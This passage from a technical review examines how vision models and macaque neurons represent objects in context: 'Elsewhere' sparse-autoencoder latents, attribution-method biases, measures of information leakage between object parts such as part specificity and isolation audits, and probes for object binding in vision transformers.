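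|---|---|---|---|
| Grass detector | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbit detector | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, the first two latents have the same activation map. Someone who saw only the map would probably label both "grass". Since the second latent is important for classifying rabbits, they might also conclude that the classifier relies on lawns to recognise rabbits, a common flaw in image classifiers. The classifier in this example would not have that flaw, and removing the rabbit from the photograph would show this.

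The background can be important for classification because the classifier uses the average over all patches, along with the class token. DINOv2 has 256 patches per image in this set-up. If a rabbit covers 40 of them, a rabbit detector with an activation of 5 on each averages 5 × 40 / 256 ≈ 0.8 over the image. An "Elsewhere" latent with an activation of only 2 on each of the other 216 patches averages about 1.7. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence like this also helps when something partly hides the object.

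They interpret the pattern as a kind of logic, "not the object, but the object exists". But the latent may fail to fire on the object only because the SAE keeps just the strongest activations. On the rabbit itself, latents for ears, fur and eyes may be strong enough to push out a general one for "rabbit in this picture". In that case the network would represent the rabbit's presence everywhere, including on the rabbit. Checking the latent's value there before the SAE discards the weaker activations would test this.

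The evidence for such latents consists of example images without a count, so it is unclear how many there are. It is also unclear how much classification depends on them. When Ro and colleagues removed the high-scoring latents from DINOv2's vectors and trained a new classifier, accuracy rose for all three sizes of the model. The removed latents may not be the same ones, because a latent that reliably fires around the object could have a low score. Even so, the result suggests that a classifier can do without much of the information that DINOv2 puts in unexpected places.

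### Neurons that respond where a face should be

Similar effects occur in brains. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) used electrodes to record from neurons in the face patches of two macaques. Face patches are areas of visual cortex where neurons respond much more to faces than to other things. The neurons had receptive fields 1 to 3 degrees wide. The researchers showed photographs 16 degrees wide and shifted them between presentations, so that a different part of the scene fell on the receptive field each time. This produced a map of the response to each part of the photograph, much like an activation map.

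The neurons responded to visible faces. In the middle face patch of both monkeys, they also responded to faces hidden behind objects and to heads covered by masks, baskets or paper bags. Arcaro and colleagues then pasted the same object into a picture twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The neurons responded more strongly to the one above the body.

Using the same object in both places rules out the object's own appearance as the cause. Other controls dealt with the body:

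- **Bodies at the centre of the receptive field.** The neurons responded only weakly to these, so they were not simply body detectors.
- **Headless bodies at eight orientations.** The researchers showed these at 81 positions. The response was strongest when the place for the missing head fell on the receptive field, even if the body was sideways. This makes it unlikely that the neurons just have a second sensitive region below the first. The match was imperfect, because feet also produced a response, especially when the body was upside down.
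- **Faces, noise, outlines and objects, with and without a body.** The body increased the response to face-shaped noise, face outlines and objects, but made no difference to intact faces.

The response to hidden faces became significant after 119 ms in one monkey and 139 ms in the other, compared with 92 and 97 ms for visible faces. In an earlier face patch, recorded in only one monkey, the response to hidden faces was significant but the effects for masks and pasted objects were not. The study's main weaknesses are that it used two animals, used 7 to 15 images in most comparisons, and pooled all the responsive sites in each array for its main results.

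*The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, a human study from earlier in 2020, supports the finding. Three face areas responded more to heads without facial features than to objects when the body was arranged correctly. The responses peaked at around 150 ms. When the body parts were arranged incorrectly, only one area responded more than it did to objects.

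Later recordings in macaques provide less direct evidence. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) reports an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of macaques. Neurons in face patches further forward responded mainly to individual facial features, with little selectivity for combinations. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the faces in the 2022 pictures were clear, and Arcaro and colleagues also found no effect of the body when faces were clear.

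*Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* (2025) found that many neurons in nearby areas responded to both faces and headless bodies, and that they combined the orientations of the two more strongly when the body was upright. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) addressed the debate about whether the brain detects a face before processing its details. If it does, a body might help with detection when the face is unclear, but none of these results establishes that.

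The macaque neurons and the image latents both respond at one location because of something at another, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to SAEs or transformers. But the neurons depend on context differently from the conditional eye detector, which had a positive interaction. For example, if the response is 8 to a face with or without a body, 4 to an object above a body, and 0 to the object alone, then the interaction between the face (the part) and the body (the rest of the whole) is 8 − 8 − 4 + 0 = −4. It is negative because the body partly substitutes for the face. In an audit, a latent that behaved like these neurons would cause false detections, not misses.

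"Elsewhere" latents fire around an object that is present, whereas the macaque neurons respond exactly where a missing face should be. The macaque recordings therefore don't show that image models have latents for expected faces, or that brains and transformers use the same mechanism.

They do suggest that such links could form because faces and bodies usually appear together. Arcaro and colleagues tested this idea with AlexNet, an early image classifier. In its later layers, the representations of faces and bodies were much more alike than those of faces and other categories. Untrained copies of the network didn't show this, so it must have come from training. However, AlexNet processes every part of an image in the same way, so it is unsuitable for testing whether a network learns where a face should be.

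### What attribution adds and where it can err

An attribution map identifies patches that may have caused an activation, which an experimenter can then remove or replace. This is enough to distinguish an "Elsewhere" latent from a grass detector, but it is less helpful when the patch that caused the activation has several properties, such as a colour and a texture.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of latents that fire on almost the same patches of the same images but represent different things, such as a pattern's presence and its density. They change a latent's activation from z to γz by adding (γ − 1)z times its decoder direction to the patch vectors. A second network then turns the altered vectors back into an image that shows the affected property.

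Gu and colleagues tested whether the altered images help by giving a language model some evidence about a latent and asking which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For latents from DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 62.8% with a written description, 66.3% with the most activating images, and 68.2% with the most activating images plus the altered ones. Adding images with low activation instead of the altered ones raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three kinds of images raised it to 74.8%. On the broader ImageNet photographs, adding the altered images to the other two kinds slightly reduced accuracy, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

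Attribution can also identify the wrong patches. Many methods, and nearly all tests of them, hide part of the image, which can itself change the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose predictions shift towards "healthy" when researchers mask unimportant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. With vision transformers, experimenters can partly avoid this bias by leaving patches out of the input instead of painting over them, as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends.

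The insertion test is especially vulnerable because it starts from a blank image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on an image classifier with 11 ways of filling in the missing pixels. Insertion scores ranked the methods fairly consistently across these, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike normal photographs. The methods that did best may therefore be those that make an unnatural image look normal soonest. Deletion tests, which start with the full image and remove the most important pixels first, avoid most of this problem, but their rankings changed depending on how the missing pixels were filled in.

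Picard and colleagues studied predictions of whole classifiers, so their figures may not apply to single latents. Still, only insertion tests have shown AttnLRP's advantage over the activation map in CLIP, and a deletion test would make it more convincing.

Attributions can also score highly for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes attributions optimised directly for their effect on a model's output. With no further constraint, they could make the vision transformer DeiT-Small produce the target class from an entirely black image in 99.5% of cases, without using any evidence from the photograph. Constraining the optimisation reduced the rate to 0.1%.

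A more direct test of the despair latent would avoid blank patches. An experimenter could photograph the same scene with the pills on the floor, with sweets in their place, and with nothing there, and measure the latent's activation at the same patch of floor each time. Repeating this with a neutral expression would show whether the activation also depends on the frown.

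## How much a part's representation carries about the rest of the object

The despair latent and the "Elsewhere" latents fire in places that look wrong, so anyone who checks the activation map may notice. The problem is harder to spot when the map correctly highlights a bird's wing but the vector there also encodes the colour of the beak. Many methods for explaining image classifiers rely on a locality assumption that the vector at a part mainly describes that part. Researchers use the term leakage when a part's vector contains information about the rest of the image.

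### Explanations that rely on locality

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as "black wing", and then predicts the class from those attributes alone. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds one for CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each of 12 body parts, the model averages DINOv3's patch vectors, giving most weight to the patches where it locates the part. It predicts wing colour from the wing's average, beak shape from the beak's average, and so on for 293 attributes.

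This link between attribute and part, which Ramachandram calls "a structural guarantee", is guaranteed only for the steps after DINOv3 has run. By then attention has mixed information from all the patches, so the wing's average can reflect the beak's colour.

One of Ramachandram's results suggests that a part's vector carries information about the rest of the object. Without annotated part positions in training, the model located bird parts at close to chance level. With annotations on all the training images, it located them far better. Yet in both cases its accuracy at naming the species stayed within a percentage point of a fully supervised baseline. If each vector described only its own patch, mislocating the parts should have reduced that accuracy. However, the parts of a bird are correlated, so a patch of breast may be enough to identify the species even if its vector contains nothing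 from other patches.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define locality more formally. The local region of a concept in an image x is the smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. One of their measures is the largest change in the prediction g for concept j that someone could cause without touching that region:

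max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, over all x′ that match x inside the local region of j

They averaged this over concepts and found that many concept models fail, even on datasets that offer no shortcuts. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its regions with learned examples. In one image, altering only pixels outside the highlighted box reduced the part's score by 75%. These were convolutional networks, so information from outside a part can leak into its representation even without attention layers.

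Both tests search for the most damaging alteration. They show that pixels outside a part can change its score, but they don't measure how much information the part's vector contains about other parts in an ordinary photograph.

### Predicting an attribute from the wrong part

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured leakage in unaltered photographs by checking whether a part's vector predicts the attributes of other parts:

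1. Divide the object into parts with PDiscoFormer, a method that finds parts without annotations.
2. Use a pretrained network to compute one vector for each part.
3. For each part, train a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all parts.
4. Score each classifier by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when images with an attribute rank above images without it.

Part specificity (PS) for a part g is how much better the matching parts predict g's attributes than the other parts do:

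PS(g) = average of mAP(g, k) over parts k that match g − average of mAP(g, k) over all other parts k

The overall score is the average of PS(g) over all parts. A score near zero means that one part is about as good as another for predicting, say, the colour of the beak.

A low score could have an innocent cause. Suppose the beak's vector predicts beak colour with an mAP of 0.60 and the legs' vector does so with 0.58, for a difference of only 0.02. Perhaps attention copied the beak's colour to the legs. Or perhaps birds with red beaks usually have red legs, so an honest description of the legs is enough to guess the beak. To find out, Aniraj and colleagues computed the part vectors in two ways:

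- **Late masking** runs the network on the whole image and then averages the patch vectors inside the part.
- **Early masking** blocks attention between parts in every layer, so the part's vector depends only on its own patches.

If the legs still score 0.58 under early masking, the colours really are correlated. If the score falls to 0.40, 0.18 of the original score probably came from leakage.

Aniraj and colleagues tested nine networks on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labeled with attributes such as "wearing hat" and "smiling". The training of the last four networks in the table was meant to make their patch vectors more local.

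| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
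| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

The evidence is strong for faces and weaker for birds. On faces, early masking multiplied part specificity by about seven on average, and the smallest increase was almost fourfold. On birds, Aniraj and colleagues describe a threefold increase, but the average in their results is about twofold, and the score for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches, rose only from 0.033 to 0.040. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that the attributes of a bird's parts are more strongly correlated than those of a face. If so, this would explain why bird scores stay low even with early masking, and it would mean that late masking on CUB measures correlation as well as leakage.

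The comparison is also flawed because the classifier receives an average of patch vectors under late masking, but seems to receive a class token computed for that part alone under early masking. Some of the increase could come from the class token being a better summary. That is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, but it could matter for the small differences on birds.

### Looking for disease in the right place

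Part specificity needs attributes that always belong to the same part. In chest X-rays a finding can appear in many places, so Aniraj and colleagues used a second measure, most predictive part overlap (MPPO). For each finding a, they identify the part k* whose classifier gives it the highest score, and check whether that part touches the area that radiologists marked:

MPPO(a) = (images with a in which k* overlaps the marked area) / (all images with a)

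The X-rays came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images with radiologists' markings on a subset. With late masking, the part that best predicted a finding missed the marked area about half the time, so a classifier might detect a disease from a chest drain while its explanation highlights part of the lung. Early masking raised the average hit rate from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv3, from 0.52 to 0.56 for DINOv2, and from 0.53 to 0.62 for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

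The averages combine results that vary widely between diseases. RAD-DINO's score for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but its score for lung lesions fell from 0.43 to 0.36. All six pneumothorax scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that they were computed from about ten images. The X-ray results are evidence that leakage occurs, but they provide little information about how large it is for any one disease.

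### The isolation audit

Aniraj and colleagues showed that a part's vector contains information about other parts, but a classifier might ignore that information. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested whether existing classifiers depend on it. They took classifiers that explain each decision by attributing evidence to image regions, and passed each region's patches through the network with the class token and a few other extra tokens, but no other patches. The classifier then applied its usual decision rule.

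They also measured leakage by changing pixels. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that the classifier credits to region n in image x. Let xₙ be the image with every region except n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. To remove a region, they replaced its pixels with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. They then calculated two measures:

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

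retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Conflation is the share of a part's evidence that changes when the other parts disappear. Retained evidence is the share that survives when the part itself disappears. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Part | Full image | Only this part left | Only this part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tail | 2 | 2 | 1 |
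| Total | 10 | | 8 |

Removing the other parts changes the evidence by 1 for the head, 2 for the wing and 0 for the tail, so conflation is 3 / 10 = 30%. Removing each part in turn leaves evidence of 4 for the head, 3 for the wing and 1 for the tail, so retained evidence is 8 / 10 = 80%. The wing is the worst case, because its score is still 3 when there is no wing. The two measures need not add up to 100%, because a part and its surroundings can contain the same information.

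These are the results on CUB, in percentages. Conflation and retained evidence are averages over 200 test images, and the filling is the mean colour.

| Classifier | Accuracy as published | Accuracy in isolation | After retraining in isolation | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu et al. | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
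| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

When parts were isolated, PDiscoFormer and the method of Zhu et al. each lost 33 points, ProtoPNet lost 40, ProtoPFormer 48 and ProtoViT 82. SOP lost only 5, as expected, because it already encodes its groups of patches separately. In the examples that Tomczyk and colleagues illustrate, existing models keep 75–95% of the evidence for a part after its pixels are removed. Across all the test images and fillings, the five classifiers other than SOP kept 62–108%. The figure can exceed 100% because removing a part sometimes increases its score.

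A low conflation score can be misleading. SOP's 20 groups of patches overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups removes very little of any one group. ProtoViT scores only 9.8% even though it fails completely in isolation. Its explained regions cover just 16% of the image, and computing the score removes only the other explained regions, so most of the image remains and can still leak information.

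### Whether isolation exaggerates the problem

The classifiers learned from whole photographs, so a wing with nothing around it is an unfamiliar input. Even a classifier with no leakage might fail on it. The fall in accuracy could therefore overstate how much the classifier depends on leaked information.

Earlier work suggests that vision transformers cope fairly well with missing patches. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) dropped patches from a vision transformer's input in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the model mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related classes. Training it with half of the patches missing made little difference. But half an image is much more than one part, since PDiscoFormer's regions average about 3% of the image each.

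In controls on CUB, Tomczyk and colleagues encoded the whole image as one "isolated" region and reproduced the published accuracy of most of the classifiers, so the procedure itself does not lower accuracy. Blocking attention between regions gave the same accuracy as removing the other patches. When they merged the regions of Zhu et al. into fewer, larger ones, accuracy gradually recovered, from 56.5% with five regions to 87.8% with one.

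In another control, Tomczyk and colleagues divided the same patches into five compact chunks by position, ignoring the classifier's own regions. The accuracy of Zhu et al.'s classifier fell to 64.3%. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that no choice of regions avoids the loss, but a classifier that does badly on fragments in general would produce the same result.

Tomczyk and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by retraining the last four layers and the decision stage of each classifier on isolated regions, so that fragments were no longer unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer recovered to within 4 points of its published accuracy, and Zhu et al.'s model to within 9. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT stayed 29, 41 and 67 points below their published accuracies. Retraining all 12 layers of Zhu et al.'s model didn't help; accuracy reached only 76.8%, apparently because the network memorised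 its training images.

Region size explains part of the remaining loss. When ProtoViT used larger parts instead of its own small regions, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. That is still 38 points below its published figure, but the improvement means the 82-point fall is a poor measure of how much ProtoViT leaks.

Retraining shows how well a design can work without leakage, whereas an auditor wants to know what the original classifier used. PDiscoFormer's recovery after retraining shows that isolated parts contain enough information to identify most birds, but not that the original model used that information. PDiscoFormer also normally keeps its backbone frozen, so some of the recovery may come simply from fine-tuning the backbone. On photographs of aircraft, its accuracy after retraining was 84.7%, compared with 50.6% for the published method.

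Measuring retained evidence answers the objection better because it removes only one part and leaves the rest of the bird intact, so the input is much closer to a normal photograph. An unfamiliar patch of plain colour might well disrupt a part's score, but it is hard to see why it would keep the score near its original value. The filling can contribute some evidence, especially when a blurred wing keeps its colour. Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier cannot leak between parts, so the evidence it retained indicates how much the filling contributes. It retained 5.9% with the mean colour, 6.2% with noise and 18.8% with blur. Most of what the other classifiers retained must therefore have come from elsewhere in the image.

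An experiment that swapped parts between birds is more convincing. Tomczyk and colleagues trained two versions of their classifier, one with isolated parts and one with ordinary attention. In 1,040 trials, they replaced one part of a bird with the same part of a bird from the second most likely species. The new part's evidence still favoured the original species 86% of the time with ordinary attention and 3% of the time with isolated parts. Missing context cannot explain the difference, because the edited input contained a full set of parts.

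Leakage is therefore large in these classifiers, but the drop in accuracy on isolated inputs doesn't measure it. Tomczyk and colleagues agree that the drop also reflects how unusual those inputs are, and warn against treating it as the share of the decision that leaks.

Tomczyk and colleagues' test of Zhu et al.'s classifier with ViT-g, DINOv2's largest backbone, shows how hard such results are to interpret. The classifier named 90.0% of birds correctly when given only the patches it had called background, and 9.3% when given only those it had called foreground. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the class evidence is in the background tokens, but real background alone could hardly identify 200 species so well. More likely, the classifier's "background" included much of the bird. If so, its explanations credited patches that didn't contain the bird but had received evidence from it through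 attention.

### Encoding the parts separately

The easiest remedy is to block one of the routes that information takes. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* traces some leakage to patches attending to the class token. Blocking this attention in DINOv2 needed no retraining and shortened the unusually long vectors of certain background patches by 76%, but it shortened vectors on the object by only about 10%. It probably does little to reduce leakage between parts, because the head and the wing can still attend to each other directly.

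Two-stage models also prevent that leakage. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), the first stage uses the whole image to select regions, and the second predicts from those regions alone. Aniraj and colleagues extend this by giving each part its own stream in the second stage, with no attention between streams.

The two stages are difficult to train together. With hard masks, where each patch is either in a part or out of it, the second stage receives no information about patches outside the mask, so its training signal can shrink a part but not expand it. Soft masks avoid this by giving each patch a weight between 0 and 1, but they let information from outside the part reach the second stage. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compute predictions with hard masks but update the first stage as if the masks were soft.

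This way of training raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. On X-rays, MPPO rose from 0.58 to 0.76. The X-ray result may overstate the improvement, because MPPO counts any overlap and the training also produces larger parts, which are more likely to touch the marked area by chance.

The second stage roughly doubles the computation, and speed falls from 310 to 143 images per second. The effect on accuracy depends on the data. The table gives mAP for birds and faces. For X-rays, it gives the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

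| Evidence used | Birds | Faces | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with leakage (single-stage model) | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated parts | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Both stages of the two-stage model, added together | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

The combined model's predictions draw partly on the first stage, which leaks information from outside the highlighted anatomy. Only the isolated stage guarantees that a diagnosis rests on that anatomy, and it scores 81.0, compared with 88.4 for the combined model. The combined model therefore does not avoid a choice between accuracy and interpretability, although Aniraj and colleagues argue that it does.

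Tomczyk and colleagues' classifier, IsoPartFormer, instead makes the combinations of parts explicit. It divides the object into six parts and encodes each alone. It then encodes each of the 15 possible pairs, and adds everything up. The score for class c is

z(c) = Σₖ z(c, part k) + Σᵤᵥ z(c, pair u, v)

Each term measures how closely a part or pair matches a learned prototype for that class. As long as the division into parts stays fixed, a term can depend only on the pixels of its own part or pair, so conflation is exactly zero. On CUB, the evidence that IsoPartFormer assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with 0.34 for the best competitor.

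IsoPartFormer with ViT-g scored 91.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same design with ordinary attention. Over 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer with ViT-g averaged 94.3%, and the best leaky competitor averaged 93.7%. But that competitor used a smaller network, and at that size IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0%.

IsoPartFormer takes more computation than an ordinary classifier, mostly because of the steps that find the object and its parts. With ViT-g, it needs 3.5 times as many operations. The smaller version needs about 33 times as many as its ordinary counterpart, because it still uses the large network to find the parts.

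The guarantee does not cover the step that finds the parts, because that step uses the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with plain colour and then let the system find the parts again, the correlation between claimed and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with that of another photograph changed 21.5% of predictions, although the background contributes nothing to the score once the parts are fixed.

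More faithful explanations were not clearly more useful to people. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people identified the correct species in 43% of trials with IsoPartFormer's explanations and 40% with Grad-CAM, a standard heat map of important pixels. When they had to judge whether a prediction was correct, their balanced accuracy was 53% with IsoPartFormer and 65% with Grad-CAM.

### What a part loses without its context

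Isolation lowered the score of Aniraj and colleagues' model by 8.5 points on faces and 6.6 on X-rays. They attribute the drop to the loss of shortcuts, such as guessing one attribute from another that often accompanies it. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that a concept predictor that uses correlated surroundings may be more accurate, but that its output no longer shows whether the concept itself is present.

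This is a good argument when the surroundings are merely correlated with the part, as leg colour is with beak colour, but it doesn't apply when they help to determine what the part is. The "big nose" attribute in CelebA depends on the size of the nose relative to the face, and the enlarged heart finding in CheXpert depends on the size of the heart relative to the chest. By Raman and colleagues' definition, the local region of such a concept extends beyond the part. The same is true of the eyes in the SVG smiley, so an eye latent that ignores a lone circle doesn't violate locality, although a test on the isolated circle would suggest that it does.

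IsoPartFormer's pair terms are one way to use context while still showing where the evidence came from. They raised accuracy on CUB by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images where single parts were most ambiguous. But they use very little of the relation between the two parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues stopped the parts in a pair from attending to each other, accuracy on CUB stayed at 91.8%. The pair terms apparently record that two appearances occur together, such as a black head and an orange breast.

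IsoPartFormer's representations may not record how the parts are arranged at all. The model centres each part on the grid before encoding it, and builds each pair from two parts that it has already centred. If the division into parts stayed the same, a bird with its head and tail swapped should get the same score as a normal one.

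## How networks encode which parts belong to which whole

A representation can include every part of a scene without recording how the parts go together. For example, a photograph might show a red car with blue wheels next to a blue car with red wheels. A list of its parts might contain a red body, a blue body, red wheels and blue wheels. If the cars swap wheels, so that each car's wheels match its body, the list stays the same. A network that stored only this list could not distinguish the two scenes.

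This is the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which object when there are several. Artificial vision models are much worse at this than the brain, especially when objects are crowded or share features, as the two cars do.

A vision transformer has more than a list of parts, because each patch's vector also contains information about the patch's position. In principle, the network could use this information to match each wheel to the body above it. It would then need some way to store those matches.

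### One direction or two

Suppose a network has worked out that a patch shows an eye in a face. It could use a single direction for the combination, or add a direction for the part to a direction for the whole:

Joint code: h = d(eye in a face)

Separate code: h = d(eye) + d(in a face)

The separate code needs far fewer directions than the joint code. For 50 parts and 200 kinds of whole, it needs 250. The joint code needs one for each combination that occurs, which is 2,000 if each whole has ten of the parts and 10,000 if each has all 50.

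The codes also differ in how they represent a part in a new whole, such as a realistic eye painted on a teapot. With the separate code, the network can combine "eye" with "in a teapot", and a latent that reads the "eye" direction should still fire. With the joint code, the network has no direction for this combination unless its training data included many such teapots. Without that direction, it may represent the eye as something else, or as an eye in a face that isn't there.

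For steering, the separate code is more convenient. An experimenter can subtract "in a human face", add "in a dog's face" and leave the eye alone, and the same change works for a nose. With a joint code, the change that turns a human eye into a dog's eye need not do anything sensible to a nose. This suggests a test. Only the separate code predicts that

h(eye in human face) − h(eye in dog's face) ≈ h(nose in human face) − h(nose in dog's face)

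A network could also mix the two codes. Proietti and Lenci found directions in Llama 2 for "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle". These directions look like terms in a separate code, but they came from word vectors without context.

Neither code identifies which individual whole a part belongs to. In a photograph of two people, "eye in a face" applies to all four eyes. To match each eye to its face, the network needs a label for each object. Most research on binding in trained networks has looked for such a label.

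### Whether two patches share an object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether patch vectors contain this information. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. For patch vectors x and y, the probes were:

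- **Linear:** σ(w · x + w · y + b)
- **Diagonal quadratic:** σ(Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ yᵢ + b)
- **Full quadratic:** σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)
- **Pointwise:** p · q, where p = softmax(Cx + c) and q = softmax(Cy + c)

Here σ turns a score into a probability, and the other letters stand for learned weights. The diagonal probe compares each number in x only with the corresponding number in y. The full quadratic probe first projects both vectors into a smaller space, so it can compare combinations of numbers. The pointwise probe assigns each patch to a class or an individual object before comparing the assignments.

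From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. A linear probe would fail however the network encoded the relation, so its poor performance is not evidence that the encoding is quadratic, though Li and colleagues treat it as such. The linear probe's score before σ for one patch from car A and one from car B is always halfway between its scores for two patches of A and two patches of B. A probe that puts both same-car pairs above the threshold must therefore put the mixed pair above it too.

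The comparison with the pointwise probes is more informative. A probe that uses only class information can't separate two cars, so the quadratic probe's advantage over it suggests that the vectors also distinguish objects within a class. The pointwise probe for individual objects was at a disadvantage, because the label "object 3" has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

These are the best results of the quadratic probe on several networks. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

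| Network | Accuracy (%) | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 |
| ViT-L trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 3.7 |

A simple threshold on the distance between the two vectors scored 77.2%, so MAE's result is very weak. Its architecture is much the same as the others', so its training is the likely reason. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, whereas DINOv2 learns to produce consistent outputs for different crops of an image, and those crops often show the same objects.

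The probe's 90.2% accuracy could also include a high error rate on same-object pairs, which make up only 27.4% of all pairs. The probe gets 9.8% of all pairs wrong, and if all those errors were on same-object pairs, it would miss 36% of them.

### Splitting a patch vector in two

Li and colleagues propose that each patch vector is a sum:

h(x) = f(x, c) + b(x)

The feature term f describes the patch, given c, the rest of the image. The binding term b is a separate code that labels the individual object the patch belongs to, and so determines which other patches belong to the same object.

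To isolate b, they used a picture of four identical red cars and cut each car into patches in the same way. Matching patches on cars A and B contain the same pixels, so their feature terms should almost cancel:

h(x_A) − h(x_B) ≈ b(x_A) − b(x_B)

They subtracted car A's patch vectors from those of the other three cars. The differences formed three clearly separated clusters, one for each car.

However, position alone could produce these clusters. Every patch on car B is the same distance and direction from its counterpart on car A, so a network that encodes position in a regular way would produce similar differences between counterparts across the whole car. Li and colleagues assume that differences in position belong to b, and prove that only position can give two identical patches different vectors. The clusters therefore show that the network distinguishes four locations, which it could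 do without grouping the patches at each location into a car.

The labels also weaken in later layers. In a picture with two identical red cars, a third car of another make and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the identical cars fairly well, but the later layers increasingly merged them. A patch's position became much harder to decode at about the same depth.

To test whether the network uses the binding term, Li and colleagues took the part of each layer 18 vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained a linear classifier to outline individual objects. Its overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average binding term of its true object, overlap rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

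Shuffling any large component of the vectors might do similar damage, and the experiment has no control for that. The improvement from averaging is unsurprising, because the experimenters used the correct outlines to decide which patches to average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### How far the signal reaches

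If all the patches of an object shared a label, a probe should match two distant patches as easily as two neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that it doesn't. For pairs from the same object, the probability that the probe calls them the same falls with their distance d, measured in patches:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks by about 63% for every λ patches of distance, and the curve flattens at c. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. CLIP had a similar curve. MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

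The distance between two patches matters much more than the size of the object. On ADE20K, the probability for pairs 10 to 15 patches apart was 0.59 in objects of 8 to 16 patches and 0.54 in objects of more than 64 patches. Accuracy on same-object pairs still fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for the largest, because large objects contain more pairs that are far apart.

Singal also measured three other effects:

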